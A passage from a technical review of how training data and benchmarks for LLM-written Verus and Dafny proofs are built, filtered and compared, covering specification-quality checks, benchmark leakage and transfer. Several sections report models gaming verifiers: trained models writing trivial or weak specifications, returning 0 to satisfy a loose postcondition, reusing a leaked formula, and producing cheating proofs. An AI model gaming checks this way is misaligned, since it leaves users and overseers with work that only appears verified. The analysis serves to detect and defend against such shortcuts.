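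The binary search shows how the scores work. Suppose v = [1, 3, 5] and k = 3. The correct answer is position 1, counting from 0, and the altered answers are 0, 2 and 7.

| Postcondition | Answer 1 (correct) | Answer 0 | Answer 2 | Answer 7 | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ r | admits | admits | admits | admits | 0% |
| r < length(v) | admits | admits | admits | rejects | 33% |
| r is a valid position and v[r] = k | admits | rejects | rejects | rejects | 100% |

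All three postconditions have a correctness of 100%, but only the full specification reaches the threshold for completeness.

SAFE uses about five correct and 20 altered test cases per function. Chen and colleagues do not require a correctness of 100% because GPT wrote some of the test cases, and a single wrong one would exclude a good specification. Requiring a completeness of 100% could also exclude good specifications, because an altered answer may still be correct. For example, if v = [3, 3, 5] and k = 3, the original answer of 0 and an altered answer of 1 are both correct, so a good specification admits both.

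The completeness score depends heavily on the altered values. If they were 7, 20 and 100 instead of 0, 2 and 7, the postcondition "r < length(v)" would reject all three and pass the filter. Random replacement can easily produce such values, so SAFE may overrate specifications that only limit the range of the result.

Tests can also miss a specification that is too strong. A postcondition that k occurs at position r and nowhere else passes the tests on v = [1, 3, 5], but it is false when the vector contains k twice. This mistake damages the data less than a weak specification does, because Verus will not accept a proof of a postcondition that the function violates on some inputs. It only wastes proof attempts.

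Chen and colleagues plotted the scores of all the specifications that SAFE's models wrote. Many accepted every correct output but also too many altered ones. Another large group rejected everything, including the correct outputs. Chen and colleagues call this group incorrect, but it may include some sound specifications, because SAFE counts a failed proof as a rejection and Verus sometimes fails to prove a true claim.

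### Testing the case for incomplete specifications

The 60% threshold allows specifications that accept up to 40% of the altered outputs. Chen and colleagues argue that SAFE needs such specifications, because a complete one may be too hard to prove while the model is still weak. But a very incomplete specification is useless, because Verus can often prove it without any annotations.

To test the filter, the team drew a random sample, as large as the filtered set, from all the generated specifications, including those SAFE had rejected. They used it to train two alternatives to the final model. The mixed model continued from the round 2 model, with filtered specifications for the earlier proofs and unfiltered ones for the latest proofs. The unfiltered model started from the original DeepSeekCoder and trained only on the latest proofs. The table gives the number of VerusBench tasks each model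 solved at the first attempt.

| Model | Verification contest (38 tasks) | MBPP (78 tasks) | Verus tutorials (23 tasks) | All (139 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered (SAFE, round 3) | 30 | 24 | 6 | 60 (43.2%) |
| Mixed | 14 | 24 | 4 | 42 (30.2%) |
| Unfiltered | 0 | 23 | 1 | 24 (17.3%) |

The result for the unfiltered model exaggerates the effect of bad specifications, because that model also trained on less data. Its training proofs came from one round, while those for the other models came from three.

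The mixed model is better evidence because it started as the round 2 model, which had solved 59 tasks. The extra training made it worse, and it solved 17 fewer. Weak specifications are a more likely cause than incorrect ones, because Verus accepts no proofs of incorrect specifications, so they could not have entered the training set. But Chen and colleagues matched the number of specifications, not the number of proofs, so the amount of training data may have differed here too.

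Almost all of the loss was on the contest programs. MBPP scores hardly changed, even for the unfiltered model. The filter therefore seems to matter most for the kind of program that SAFE's training had helped most.

The experiment supports removing the worst specifications, but it does not test the argument that incomplete ones are useful. That would require a comparison with a stricter filter, such as one requiring at least 90% completeness. The 60% threshold remains a reasonable guess.

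### Checking specifications without tests

AlphaVerus has no test cases for its translations from Dafny, so Aggarwal and colleagues use two other checks.

The comparison model receives the Dafny program and its Verus translation, with instructions to list the preconditions and postconditions of both, compare them step by step, and decide whether they are the same. It should ignore changes that Verus requires, such as a reasonable limit on input size. For a Fibonacci function, the prompt gives n ≤ 47 as an acceptable limit and n ≤ 5 as an unacceptable one. AlphaVerus samples 32 answers and rejects the translation if the model finds a difference in enough of them.

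The exploit model receives only the specification and tries to satisfy it with a trivial program. According to its prompt, such a program usually has one to five lines, uses no complex data structures and returns a constant. AlphaVerus samples 32 programs and discards the translation if Verus accepts any of them. The prompt's example is a function meant to calculate a power of two, whose postcondition only requires that the result equals itself. Successful exploits become examples in later prompts, which should make the exploit model better at finding weaknesses.

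For the binary search, a program that always returns 0 would satisfy both "0 ≤ r" and "r < length(v)", because the precondition ensures that the vector is not empty. This would show that both conditions demand too little. No program that always returns the same value satisfies the full specification.

When the search succeeds, Verus has proved that the trivial program satisfies the specification on every input. This is much stronger evidence of weakness than a model's assessment. But a failed search does not show that the specification is strong, because the exploit needs a proof. For example, if a sorting function's postcondition requires only ascending order, the exploit model can write a program that returns an empty list, which Verus accepts without annotations. If the postcondition also requires the original length, the program has to build a list of zeros, which takes a loop and several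 invariants. The second specification is still far too weak, but a model that is bad at Verus may fail to produce a verified exploit.

Exploit search can also reject good tasks. The right program for a simple specification may be one line long, and the exploit model might find it. Losing some easy examples this way probably matters little for training.

An exploit search also cannot detect a specification that is strong but wrong. For example, the faulty translation that replaced the sequence T with n(n + 1)/2 requires one exact answer for every input. The comparison model should have caught this error but did not. AlphaVerus could have generated test cases by running the source programs, and a test with n = 4 would have exposed the mistake.

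### An audit of AlphaVerus's translations

Yang and colleagues, who built the repair system ExVerus, later wanted to use the Dafny2Verus collection as a benchmark. They found that many of its tasks had tautological preconditions and postconditions, conditions that are true whatever the program does. They asked a language model five times, with slightly different prompts, whether each program's specification made the task trivial. Removing the tasks judged trivial by majority vote left 67.

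They don't give a starting count in their description of the audit. They credit the collection to Aggarwal and colleagues, so it is the same one by name, but they cite the 2025 conference version of the AlphaVerus paper, and the count of 247 programs comes from the 2024 preprint. If they started with all 247, they kept 27% of the tasks, which is a plausible estimate rather than a measured rate.

The judge may also have been too strict. A tautological condition is harmless if the rest of the specification is strong. In the gcd example, the condition `b ≥ 0` is always true for an unsigned number, but the problem is the postcondition. Yang and colleagues do not report comparing the judge's verdicts with human ones.

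Even so, the audit revealed a weakness in AlphaVerus's filters. Tautological postconditions should be the easiest for the exploit model to exploit, and it is unclear why so many got through. The 67 remaining tasks are also relatively easy. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o and a simple repair loop to complete the proofs for 82% of them, compared with 43% of VerusBench.

### What this means for PSV

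Wilf and colleagues describe PSV's verification signal as non-exploitable. PSV takes its starting problems from the Dafny2Verus collection and predates the audit, so those problems probably included many of the tautological ones.

The claim is right in the narrow sense that Verus accepts a solution only if it satisfies the specification, unless the solution contains one of the known cheats. But the solver can exploit a weak specification. If a postcondition only requires a result of at least zero, a program that returns 0 earns full credit. PSV checks that new specifications are well formed and not duplicates, but neither check measures how much they demand.

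Weak specifications may also spread through the loop. The solver usually succeeds on them, so PSV labels them easy, and each prompt for new problems includes three easy examples. The proposer could then write similarly weak specifications. PSV limits the damage because it trains on only one solution per problem and never trains the proposer, so nothing rewards the proposer for writing weaker specifications.

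PSV's results on MBPP suggest that the solver learns to write more than trivial programs. People wrote those specifications, and PSV did far better on them than expert iteration without new problems. Its score on Dafny2Verus is harder to interpret, because a trivial program may satisfy some of those tasks. Wilf and colleagues' comparison between methods on that benchmark is more reliable than the absolute score, because all the methods were tested on the same tasks. A useful experiment would restart PSV from the 67 audited tasks and check whether the scores on MBPP and HumanEval change.

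### Evidence from Dafny and Java

Weak specifications are also a problem in other verification languages. *Re:Form*, which trains models to write specifications for existing Dafny code, gives the clearest example of a model learning to write weak ones. When the reward depended only on syntax and Dafny verification, the verification rate rose but specification quality kept falling. The model left out clauses that Dafny could not verify and wrote trivial ones.

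The *Re:Form* team added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. Dafny checks two implications:

- reference precondition ⇒ new precondition
- reference precondition ⇒ (new postcondition ⇒ reference postcondition)

The new specification must therefore allow every input that the reference allows, and guarantee at least as much about the result on those inputs. For the binary search, "r < length(v)" fails the second check because a valid position need not contain k. A model also cannot pass by writing an impossible postcondition, because Dafny separately verifies the code against it.

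The extra reward lowered the verification rate slightly but improved the specifications considerably. The reward's main limit is that it requires a reference specification for every program. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote *Re:Form*'s references, so a model can earn the reward by matching a weak specification from Claude.

Tan found a related problem when training a 7-billion-parameter model to write verified Dafny programs for given specifications. The average reward on held-out problems rose from 2.2% to a peak of 58.1%. Tan inspected the model's answers to five of these problems and found two common shortcuts. One problem, about packing cowbells, required only that the result be at least zero, and the model returned 0. Another asked for the remaining area of a farm, but its specification included a helper function with the complete formula, and the model called that function.

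The farm specification allows only the right answer, so it isn't weak, but it contains the formula for computing that answer. Verus makes this formula harder to reuse, because executable code cannot call specification-only functions, though a model can still copy the formula into its code.

Five problems are too few to estimate how often this happens, but Tan's later filtering gives a rough idea. Claude Opus 4.5 rated 2,334 Dafny tasks on a scale from 0 to 3 for how faithful the specification was to the problem, how much of the solution it leaked, and how difficult the task was. Of these, 1,149 passed the filter. Of the 677 tasks from APPS, the source of the cowbell and farm problems, 196 passed. The rejections overstate the number of bad specifications, because the filter also removed tasks that were just too easy.

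On the filtered tasks, the reward peaked at 24.7% and ended at 9.7%. Harder problems, a different output format and fewer shortcuts probably all contributed to the drop from the first experiment.

The most systematic measurement is *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026), which collected 14,936 verifier-accepted specifications for Java methods. Language models wrote 14,187 of them, and two older tools that do not use language models wrote the rest. Of all the specifications, 22.7% had no postcondition. In 1,888 cases, the output was the original method without a specification. The rate varied with the prompt, from 2.6% for one family of prompts to about a third for two others, so better instructions can remove the most obvious cases.

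Misu and colleagues then tested how much behaviour the specifications describe. They extend the method that SAFE uses in three ways:

- They score preconditions as well as postconditions, using inputs on which the method works and inputs on which it fails.
- They alter outputs by small amounts. For an integer result o, they try o ± 1, o ± 2 and 0, which makes it harder for a simple range check to score well.
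- For each test, the verifier tries to prove both that the specification admits the output and that it rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, they leave the test out of the score, whereas SAFE would count it as a rejection.

Only 35.6% of the verified specifications held on most valid executions and rejected most wrong outputs. One specification that failed was for a method that changes the case of a letter and leaves other characters unchanged. Its postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter becomes some capital letter, so it allows "a" to become "Q". Its precondition is also too strict, because it excludes characters such as "+" that the method handles correctly.

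The 35.6% figure is approximate. Two doctoral students rated 100 specifications without seeing the scores, and their joint judgement of whether each was adequate matched the automatic one in 67 cases. Most disagreements were about preconditions.

These rates don't carry over directly to Verus. In the vericoding benchmark, about 9% of specifications were weak in a small hand-checked sample that included Verus tasks, far fewer than the Java study would suggest. The rate depends on who wrote the specifications, what the checkers counted as weak and which filters had already been applied. But all of these studies found weak specifications among programs or tasks that had already passed an automatic check, so a team should measure the rate in its own data.

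### Choosing a check

Test cases, model judges and exploit searches make different mistakes. The amounts of work in the table come from SAFE, ExVerus and AlphaVerus respectively.

| Check | What it needs | Work per specification | What it can miss | What it can wrongly reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | Known correct outputs | About 25 Verus runs | Faults on untested inputs, and wrong outputs unlike the altered ones | Specifications that Verus cannot evaluate |
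| Model judge | A capable model | 5 answers from a model | Subtle gaps and wrong formulas | Specifications with harmless redundant conditions |
| Exploit search | A model that can write some Verus | 32 short programs and up to 32 Verus runs | Weak specifications whose exploits need a difficult proof, and strong but wrong specifications | Good specifications of very simple functions |

Test cases are the best choice where they exist, because the verdict does not depend on a model's judgment and the scores show how a specification fails. Testing one specification takes little compute, since the function's body is removed and each Verus run is small. The total can still be large. SAFE's first round produced 102,549 specifications, which would take about 2.6 million Verus runs at 25 runs each.

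A team can often make test cases when its source has none. For translated programs, it can run the originals. For programs that come with verified code, like VeruSyn's, it can run that code and alter the outputs. The unaltered outputs always satisfy the specification, so they can't test its correctness, but the altered ones can still measure its completeness.

PSV's proposer writes specifications without code, so there is no code to run at first. Searching for exploits would take little extra compute, because the solver already writes ten solutions to each problem and Verus already checks them. If an accepted solution ignores its inputs and returns a constant, the specification is probably too weak. This check would catch the cowbell problem but not a weak specification that no solution happens to exploit, so it is still worth having a stronger model judge a sample.

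Specifications that demand too little can be repaired instead of rejected. Misu and colleagues gave their scores to three coding agents, including Codex and Claude Code, as feedback while the agents were writing Java specifications. All three then produced adequate specifications for more tasks, as measured on tests they had not seen. Because the scores are separate, an agent can tell whether to change the precondition or the postcondition and whether to make it stricter or looser. ATLAS also repairs specifications during generation. In a small collection, where every program is valuable, repairing a weak specification is probably better than discarding it along with its program.

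## Testing the trained model without leakage or unfair comparison

A benchmark score is good evidence of skill only if the training data contains neither the test problems nor close copies of them. Researchers call this overlap leakage or contamination, and it is hard to avoid for Verus because training programs and test tasks come from the same few collections.

### How one exercise ends up on both sides

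The Verus version of MBPP came from a Dafny version. In *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2024) started from 427 hand-checked MBPP exercises in Python. They removed 82 that depend on Python's own types or libraries and randomly sampled the rest. They ended up with 153 verified Dafny solutions, of which they wrote 50 and GPT-4 wrote 103.

That collection then went in two directions. Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues (2024), in *DafnyBench*, combined 556 programs from GitHub, 62 from a textbook-style collection called Clover, and 164 from the Dafny version of MBPP. VerusBench takes 78 of its 150 tasks from the Dafny version of MBPP and 11 from Clover. More than half of VerusBench therefore shares its origins with the source that AlphaVerus translates:

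```
MBPP exercise (Python) -> Dafny version
    Dafny version -> DafnyBench -> AlphaVerus translation -> prompt example
    Dafny version -> VerusBench -> test task
```

AlphaVerus skips programs that Dafny verifies without annotations. By Loughridge and colleagues' count, at most 92 of the 562 programs it tried to translate therefore came from MBPP. HumanEval is not a listed source of DafnyBench, but Aggarwal and colleagues found significant overlap between the two as well. DafnyBench's GitHub files probably include solutions to the same common exercises.

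GPT-4 wrote the first version of many MBPP specifications in VerusBench, although people checked them, so Chen and colleagues' description of the benchmark's specifications as human-written needs qualification. Problems that GPT-4 failed to solve were less likely to enter the collection, so the test may be easier than MBPP as a whole.

Leakage can also happen before anyone makes synthetic data. The GitHub programs in DafnyBench were public by the end of 2023, and Loughridge and colleagues warn that models may have trained on them. Tan reports that the best score on DafnyBench rose from about 68% to 89% with newer models, and takes this as evidence of rapid progress. Much of the gain is probably real, but the newer models also had more opportunity to train on the answers.

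### Comparing examples with test programs

Aggarwal and colleagues used GPT-4 to check for overlap between the examples in their collection and the test programs. For each pair, they asked GPT-4 four times whether the two were similar. If it answered yes more than twice, they left the example out of the prompt for that test program but could still use it in prompts for others.

A simpler check would search for identical sequences of words or symbols, known as n-grams. These three conditions show why that works badly:

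```
Dafny, smallest element   forall i :: 0 <= i < s.Length ==> min <= s[i]
Verus, smallest element   forall|k: int| 0 <= k < a.len() ==> low <= a[k]
Verus, threshold check    forall|k: int| 0 <= k < v.len() ==> v[k] < t
```

The first two lines express the same condition, but their longest common sequence is two symbols, `0 <=`. The last two lines come from different problems and share a sequence of ten symbols. Translation changes the syntax and often the names, while unrelated Verus programs repeat the same standard phrases. N-gram matching can therefore miss translated copies and flag unrelated programs.

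Aggarwal and colleagues report that GPT-4 did much better than n-grams and agreed well with their own reading, but they give no error rates. Their threshold of three yeses out of four also looks too strict. Suppose GPT-4 recognises a real match 70% of the time and the four answers are independent. Requiring three yeses would catch 65% of the matches, while requiring only one would catch 99%. If each answer also wrongly flagged 5% of unrelated pairs, the looser rule would remove about 46 of the 247 examples for each test program, which is a small loss for a system that uses only a few examples at a time.

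A team can leave an example out for a single test program only when it is prompting a model. A fine-tuned model keeps what it learned from the example, so the team has to remove every match before training. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (PSV) reports no overlap check, although PSV starts from AlphaVerus's translations and one experiment tests the solver on MBPP. PSV trains on its own solutions rather than AlphaVerus's, so only the problems can leak. Its comparison with expert iteration is still fair because both methods start from the same specifications.

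### Holding back a split or a whole project

SAFE takes its MBPP training programs only from the official training split. Chen and colleagues describe the Dafny collection behind VerusBench as a version of the MBPP test set, which would mean the training programs and the benchmark don't overlap. But Misu and colleagues describe the collection as a random sample from all the hand-checked exercises and mention no restriction to the test split. MBPP's loading script on Hugging Face uses tasks 11 to 510 for testing and tasks 601 to 974 for training. Some VerusBench tasks may therefore come from the training range, which anyone with the original task numbers could check.

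Any such leakage does not seem to have helped SAFE much. Its final model solved only 24 of the 78 MBPP tasks on the first attempt, a much lower success rate than on the verification contest programs.

*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* uses a stricter separation for systems code. About 30% of VeruSyn's log examples came from three projects in VeruSAGE-Bench, and the rest came from programs VeruSyn generated. Di and colleagues therefore excluded all 289 tasks in those three projects and tested on the other 560. Splitting individual tasks at random would have been much weaker, because two tasks from one project can share hundreds of lines of definitions and have similar proofs.

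Leaving out whole projects prevents the model from learning a test project's definitions through the logs. It does not rule out three other routes:

- Qwen2.5-Coder, the base model, may have seen the test projects on GitHub during its original training. This matters little when comparing datasets on the same base model, but more when comparing Qwen with Claude.
- Different projects can share libraries, authors and proof techniques. A good score shows that the model can handle a new project, but not necessarily an unfamiliar kind of system.
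- VeruSyn's 6.9 million generated programs may resemble test tasks. VerusBench has 23 tasks from Verus tutorials, and experts wrote VeruSyn's seed programs from the Verus tutorial. Di and colleagues report no overlap check for these.

The tutorial overlap probably does not explain most of VeruSyn's score on VerusBench. A model trained only on the tutorial programs solved 59% of the tasks within 100 attempts, compared with 71% for one trained only on self-generated programs.

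The paper attributes its example training log to Node Replication, a test project, but the log is about page tables, which belong to NRKernel, a training project. The label is probably a mistake, and publishing a list of the tasks behind the logs could settle this.

### How one method can score 65.7% or 6.5%

Even without leakage, two scores for the same method may measure different things. Aggarwal and colleagues report 65.7% for AlphaVerus on verified code generation with MBPP, while Wilf and colleagues report 6.5% for the AlphaVerus method on the same benchmark.

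| Model | Tree search | Attempts counted | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | yes | 256, then repairs | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | 256 | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | no | 10 | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | no | 1 | 6.5% |

Both reports can be correct. Counting ten attempts instead of one almost quadruples the smaller model's score. Tree search adds less than seven points to the larger model's score. Model size and the remaining difference in attempts account for the rest of the gap between the scores, but the published results do not separate their effects.

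Readers can't convert one of these scores into another, because the average success rate doesn't show how success varies between tasks. If the 3B model had a 6.5% chance on every task, it would solve about 49% of them within ten attempts. It solved only half that share, because it had a good chance on some tasks and almost none on others. Publishing the number of successes for each task would let readers calculate pass@k for any k up to the number of attempts.

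Evaluations described in similar terms can also differ. DafnyBench allows ten attempts but gives the model the error message after each failure. Its score therefore measures successive repairs, whereas pass@10 usually refers to ten independent attempts. Task counts for Dafny2Verus also differ, with Wilf and colleagues reporting 274 problems and Aggarwal and colleagues reporting 247 programs.

### AlphaVerus against SAFE on proof completion

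The claim that AlphaVerus outperforms SAFE on proof completion rests on their MBPP scores of 75.7% and 59.0%, or about 59 and 46 of 78 tasks. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 13 tasks, but the systems differ in almost every other way.

| | AlphaVerus | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | DeepSeekCoder, 33 billion parameters |
| Use of the data | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning |
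| First attempts | 256 in the usual setting | 10 |
| Repairs | Tree search, up to 256 | One round, up to 100 |

SAFE's code was not public at the time, so Aggarwal and colleagues took its score from the SAFE paper. They themselves ran AutoVerus, the third system in the comparison, but with a 70B model instead of GPT-4o, the model its prompts were developed for. So its 65.4% is not a like-for-like result either.

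The comparison shows only that AlphaVerus, with a larger model and a larger budget, solved more of these tasks. SAFE's data gave better results in the fine-tuning test by Di and colleagues, but that test compared the datasets rather than the complete systems. A direct test of the systems would use the same base model and the same total number of tokens for both.

### How many attempts to allow

Di and colleagues argue that success within 100 attempts is a more useful measure than success at the first attempt, because Verus can identify the correct proof. The choice of measure can change the ranking. On VerusBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 46% at the first attempt and VeruSyn's final model scored 18%, but within 100 attempts VeruSyn's model led by 75% to 72%.

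The argument is sound for proof completion if the user can afford the attempts. On systems tasks, Sonnet solved 46% with 100 attempts, at an average cost of $8.04, while VeruSyn's model solved 39% with the same number of attempts for $0.17. Five Sonnet attempts solved 36% and would cost about $0.40, so the smaller model did better for less money. A comparison at equal cost can therefore favour a different model from a comparison at equal attempts. These prices cover only tokens, and each attempt also needs a Verus run.

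Aggarwal and colleagues found a similar effect with two Llama models. The 8B model reached a success rate of 55% at about a quarter of the 70B model's cost, although the 70B model could solve more tasks with a large enough budget.

More attempts also give a model more chances to cheat. If 1% of its outputs are cheating proofs that Verus accepts, there is a 63% chance that 100 attempts at a task include at least one, and a 99.8% chance that 600 attempts do. Every accepted output therefore needs a cheat check. Even if the checker missed only one cheat in a hundred, 600 attempts would still produce a false success on about 6% of otherwise unsolved tasks.

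The DafnyBench rules forbid changing preconditions or postconditions, and they forbid using `assume false` or an attribute that turns verification off. As written, they leave a gap because they do not forbid assuming some other unproved claim.

### What a result should state

A result is much easier to compare with others if it states:

1. The task (proof completion or verified code generation), the benchmark version and the number of test problems.
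2. The base model, its training data and any examples in the prompt.
3. The number of first attempts and repairs, the search method, and the successes for each task.
4. The cost in tokens or money, and any time limit.
5. The Verus version and the checks for cheating.
6. The method used to find overlap, the number of examples removed, and the score with and without them.
7. The treatment of tasks that a model could not attempt.

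The last item affects VeruSyn's comparison with Sonnet. Di and colleagues dropped 47 of the 560 systems tasks because they were too long for Qwen and counted them as failures, apparently for every model. Sonnet accepts longer inputs and might have solved some of them, so counting them as failures could have lowered its score by up to eight percentage points.

Microsoft's *About the Leaderboard* describes a public ranking for VerusBench and VeruSAGE-Bench that aims to standardise benchmarks and make comparisons transparent. A shared ranking can ensure that models are tested on the same tasks under the same rules, but a model's training data may still contain public solutions.

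### Newer Verus benchmarks

Several benchmarks from 2026 address parts of the problem. Zhao and colleagues built AlgoVeri because earlier benchmarks covered different tasks in each language, so their scores couldn't be compared directly. AlgoVeri's specifications match across languages, which makes it a good test of differences between them, but its tasks are textbook algorithms, which are likely to appear in training data.

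Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues (2026) made *VerusWeave* to test models on proofs about concurrent programs, in which several threads run at once. They removed proof annotations from four open-source projects to make 75 focused tasks, along with 17 larger versions in which an agent has to restore all the selected proofs in a module. They block web searches, inspect the logs, and repeat any run that accessed an outside solution. A separate container then checks each answer with Verus and a cheat checker. They acknowledge that the models may still have trained on the original proofs. *VerusWeave* also shares two projects with VeruSAGE-Bench, so it is not an independent test for a model trained on all of that benchmark.

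In its first results, four agent programs that all used GPT-5.6 Luna repaired between 56 and 64 of the 75 focused tasks. The surrounding software therefore affects the score, and readers can't see that effect if a paper names only the model.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) provides 581 specification-writing tasks from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. It runs each specification on hidden tests, including "hacks", which are inputs that contestants designed to break other people's solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.8% of the tasks. The benchmark also includes a semi-automatic process for adding new problems, so evaluators can choose ones that appeared after a model's training. Ribeiro and colleagues list another contest-based benchmark, VeriContest, with 946 problems that cover specifications, code and proofs.

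The strongest protection against leaked proofs is to test on tasks that have no proof yet. Microsoft reports that the best agent in the VeruSAGE-Bench study completed over 90% of a separate set of system proofs that human experts had not finished. The model could not have memorised those proofs, although it may have seen related code. Such tasks are scarce, and each works only until someone publishes its proof.

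## How far the gains transfer to other models, other tasks and systems code

A training set for Verus is more useful if it also helps models other than the one that produced it, and helps with programs unlike those it contains. Transfer between models is the easiest to test, because researchers can put one model's accepted programs directly into another model's prompt.

### Giving one model's examples to another

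Aggarwal and colleagues made their Verus translations with Llama 3.1 70B, then used them as prompt examples for three other models. The task was to generate verified code for the 85 HumanEval functions, and none of the models received further training.

| Model | Ordinary few-shot prompt | With AlphaVerus's examples | Extra functions solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8% | 18.8% | 6 |
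| Llama 3.1 70B (made the examples) | 11.8% | 27.1% | 13 |
| Qwen-32B | 14.1% | 27.1% | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 27.1% | 37.7% | 9 |

Qwen-32B gained nearly as much as the model that wrote the examples, so a model does not need to have written the examples to benefit from them. GPT-4o's 37.7% is also higher than the 32.9% that Llama 70B reached with tree search. Llama 8B's gain is weaker evidence because it amounts to only six functions.

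AlphaVerus did much worse in a later test with a newer model. *KVERUS* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaVerus with Claude Sonnet 4.0 on 313 small tasks from VerusBench, MBPP and HumanEval, and it solved 78. The same model solved 139 with an ordinary prompt and up to ten rounds of feedback from Verus.

Outdated examples may explain much of this. The AlphaVerus collection dates from 2024, and the test used a Verus release from August 2025 that requires `decreases` clauses. On HumanEval, AlphaVerus solved four of the 85 tasks. KVerus, which Liu and colleagues built, solved 54, but only four without its up-to-date Verus documentation. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the examples, though, because Liu and colleagues could not get AlphaVerus's prompts and wrote their own. Prompt examples can transfer between models, but, like training data, they need to be updated as Verus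 changes.

### From translated Dafny to other small problems

Wilf and colleagues tested whether the gains from PSV, the system in which a model sets itself problems, transfer between problem sets. In the experiment described earlier, the loop started from the benchmark's own specifications. For the transfer test, they started it from the translated Dafny programs and tested the trained 3-billion-parameter solver on MBPP and HumanEval.

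| Method | MBPP pass@1 | MBPP pass@10 | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaVerus prompt, no training | 6.5% | 24.6% | 7.2% | 18.0% |
| Expert iteration, no new problems | 11.0% | 31.2% | 11.0% | 20.0% |
| PSV | 25.3% | 41.5% | 16.2% | 23.1% |

Training on the new problems more than doubled the first-attempt score on MBPP and raised it by about half on HumanEval. The advantage shrinks with more attempts, to only three points on HumanEval with ten attempts, where PSV's score has a standard error of two points. The training therefore mostly made the solver more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

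When the loop started from the benchmark's own specifications, it reached 36.8% on MBPP and 19.1% on HumanEval. Starting from translated Dafny instead preserved about 60% of the MBPP gain and 75% of the HumanEval gain over the AlphaVerus prompt.

Ordinary expert iteration scored 11.0% on MBPP after training on translated Dafny, compared with 3.8% after training on MBPP's own specifications, few of which the untrained model could solve. A weak model may benefit more from a starting set it can partly solve than from one that closely matches the final task.

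Increasing the proposer's questions from 4,000 to 32,000 per round raised pass@1 on MBPP from 21.8% to 32.0%, but HumanEval stayed at about 14%. The questions derived from the Dafny translations probably don't cover what HumanEval tests. The model's small size can't be the whole reason, because HumanEval scores did rise with more questions when the loop started from HumanEval's own specifications.

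*Propose, Solve, Verify* cites AlphaVerus as earlier evidence that transfer from translated Dafny to HumanEval is limited. This is hard to reconcile with AlphaVerus's results, in which the translated examples more than doubled Llama 70B's score on HumanEval. An example in the prompt can fix a model's syntax on any task, so the first gain may be large and later ones small.

Training on VeruSyn's data produced a similar gap on proof completion. After training on all of it, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 69% of MBPP within 100 attempts, up from 4%, but only 24% of HumanEval, up from 10%. HumanEval tasks, like systems code, depend on helper lemmas much more than the VerusBench tasks do, so the weak transfer to HumanEval suggests that transfer to larger programs may also be weak.

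### Transfer to systems code

The most direct comparison is still in *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, where Di and colleagues trained the same Qwen model separately on data from SAFE, AlphaVerus and VeruSyn. With 100 attempts per task, the untrained model solved 10% of the systems tasks. It solved 6% after training on SAFE's data, 11% after training on AlphaVerus's and 39% after training on VeruSyn's.

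VeruSyn's generated programs alone gave 15%, and its agent logs alone gave 35%. The results vary a great deal between projects.

| Project | Tasks | Untrained | Programs only | Logs only | Both | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory allocator | 89 | 9% | 38% | 43% | 54% | 64% |
| Node Replication (copies of a data structure) | 29 | 24% | 38% | 55% | 69% | 86% |
| IronKV (key-value store) | 118 | 13% | 17% | 33% | 40% | 54% |
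| Anvil library (temporal logic) | 104 | 18% | 15% | 56% | 56% | 69% |
| Anvil controller (cluster management) | 63 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 6% |
| Atmosphere (operating system) | 157 | 4% | 3% | 24% | 25% | 24% |
| All | 560 | 10% | 15% | 35% | 39% | 46% |

The generated programs helped considerably with the memory allocator, but not with the temporal-logic library or the operating system. Adding them to the logs made almost no difference on those two projects either. The scores for the Anvil controller are low partly because 44 of its 63 tasks were too long for Qwen and counted as failures, which capped the scores at 30%.

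The IronKV function that removes an element from a sorted list shows what the trained model can do. In simplified notation, with the model's proof:

```
remove(list, i) returns k
    requires    list is sorted and has no duplicates
                i < length(list)
    ensures     list is still sorted, without duplicates
                k = the element that was at position i
                list = the old list without position i
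                set of list = set of old list, without k

    k := take out the element at position i
    assert  elements before i have not moved           <- proof
    assert  elements after i have moved down by one    <- proof
    return k
```

The last postcondition is the difficult one because it depends on the list having no duplicates. Otherwise, a second copy of k would still be in the list. The human proof is written in terms of the sets, and an agent running on o4-mini wrote more than 20 lines that check both directions of the equality. The trained Qwen model described only what happens to the list, and Verus proved the rest. Di and colleagues chose this single example, but IronKV was not among the projects used for the training logs.

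### How much of the data systems code needs

Di and colleagues also trained Qwen on random samples of the generated programs, from 0.5% (about 34,500 programs) to 10% (about 690,000). On VerusBench, scores rose steadily with sample size and had largely levelled off by 5–10%. On systems code, models trained only on the programs scored between 12% and 18% at every sample size. Models that were then trained on the logs in a second stage scored between 35% and 40% even with the 0.5% sample, and larger samples hardly changed the score.

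Training on the logs alone raised Qwen from 10% to 35%, which contradicts Di and colleagues' claim, in the introduction to their paper, that logs alone cannot really help a model with weak Verus skills. The generated programs do help when the model can repair its failures. With up to 500 repairs per task, the model reached 41% after training on the logs alone and 49% after training on the full dataset. The 1.2 million repair examples among the generated programs may account for part of that difference.

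The logs also depend partly on the generated programs, because the agent proves programs from VeruSyn's collection in 3,171 of the 4,557 log examples. The other 1,386 come from three real systems. Di and colleagues did not train on the two groups separately, so it is unclear whether the model mainly learned to reason about proofs in general or learned from seeing systems code. This matters for a new verification language, which would have generated programs but perhaps no verified systems. Training on only the 3,171 examples would help answer the question, and it would need little compute, since training on the full set of logs takes about two hours on 32 GPUs.

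The gain on systems code came with a loss on small programs. This table gives VerusBench scores, without repair, before and after the second stage.

| Training | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated programs | 57% | 64% | 72% | 79% |
| Generated programs, then logs | 18% | 35% | 42% | 75% |

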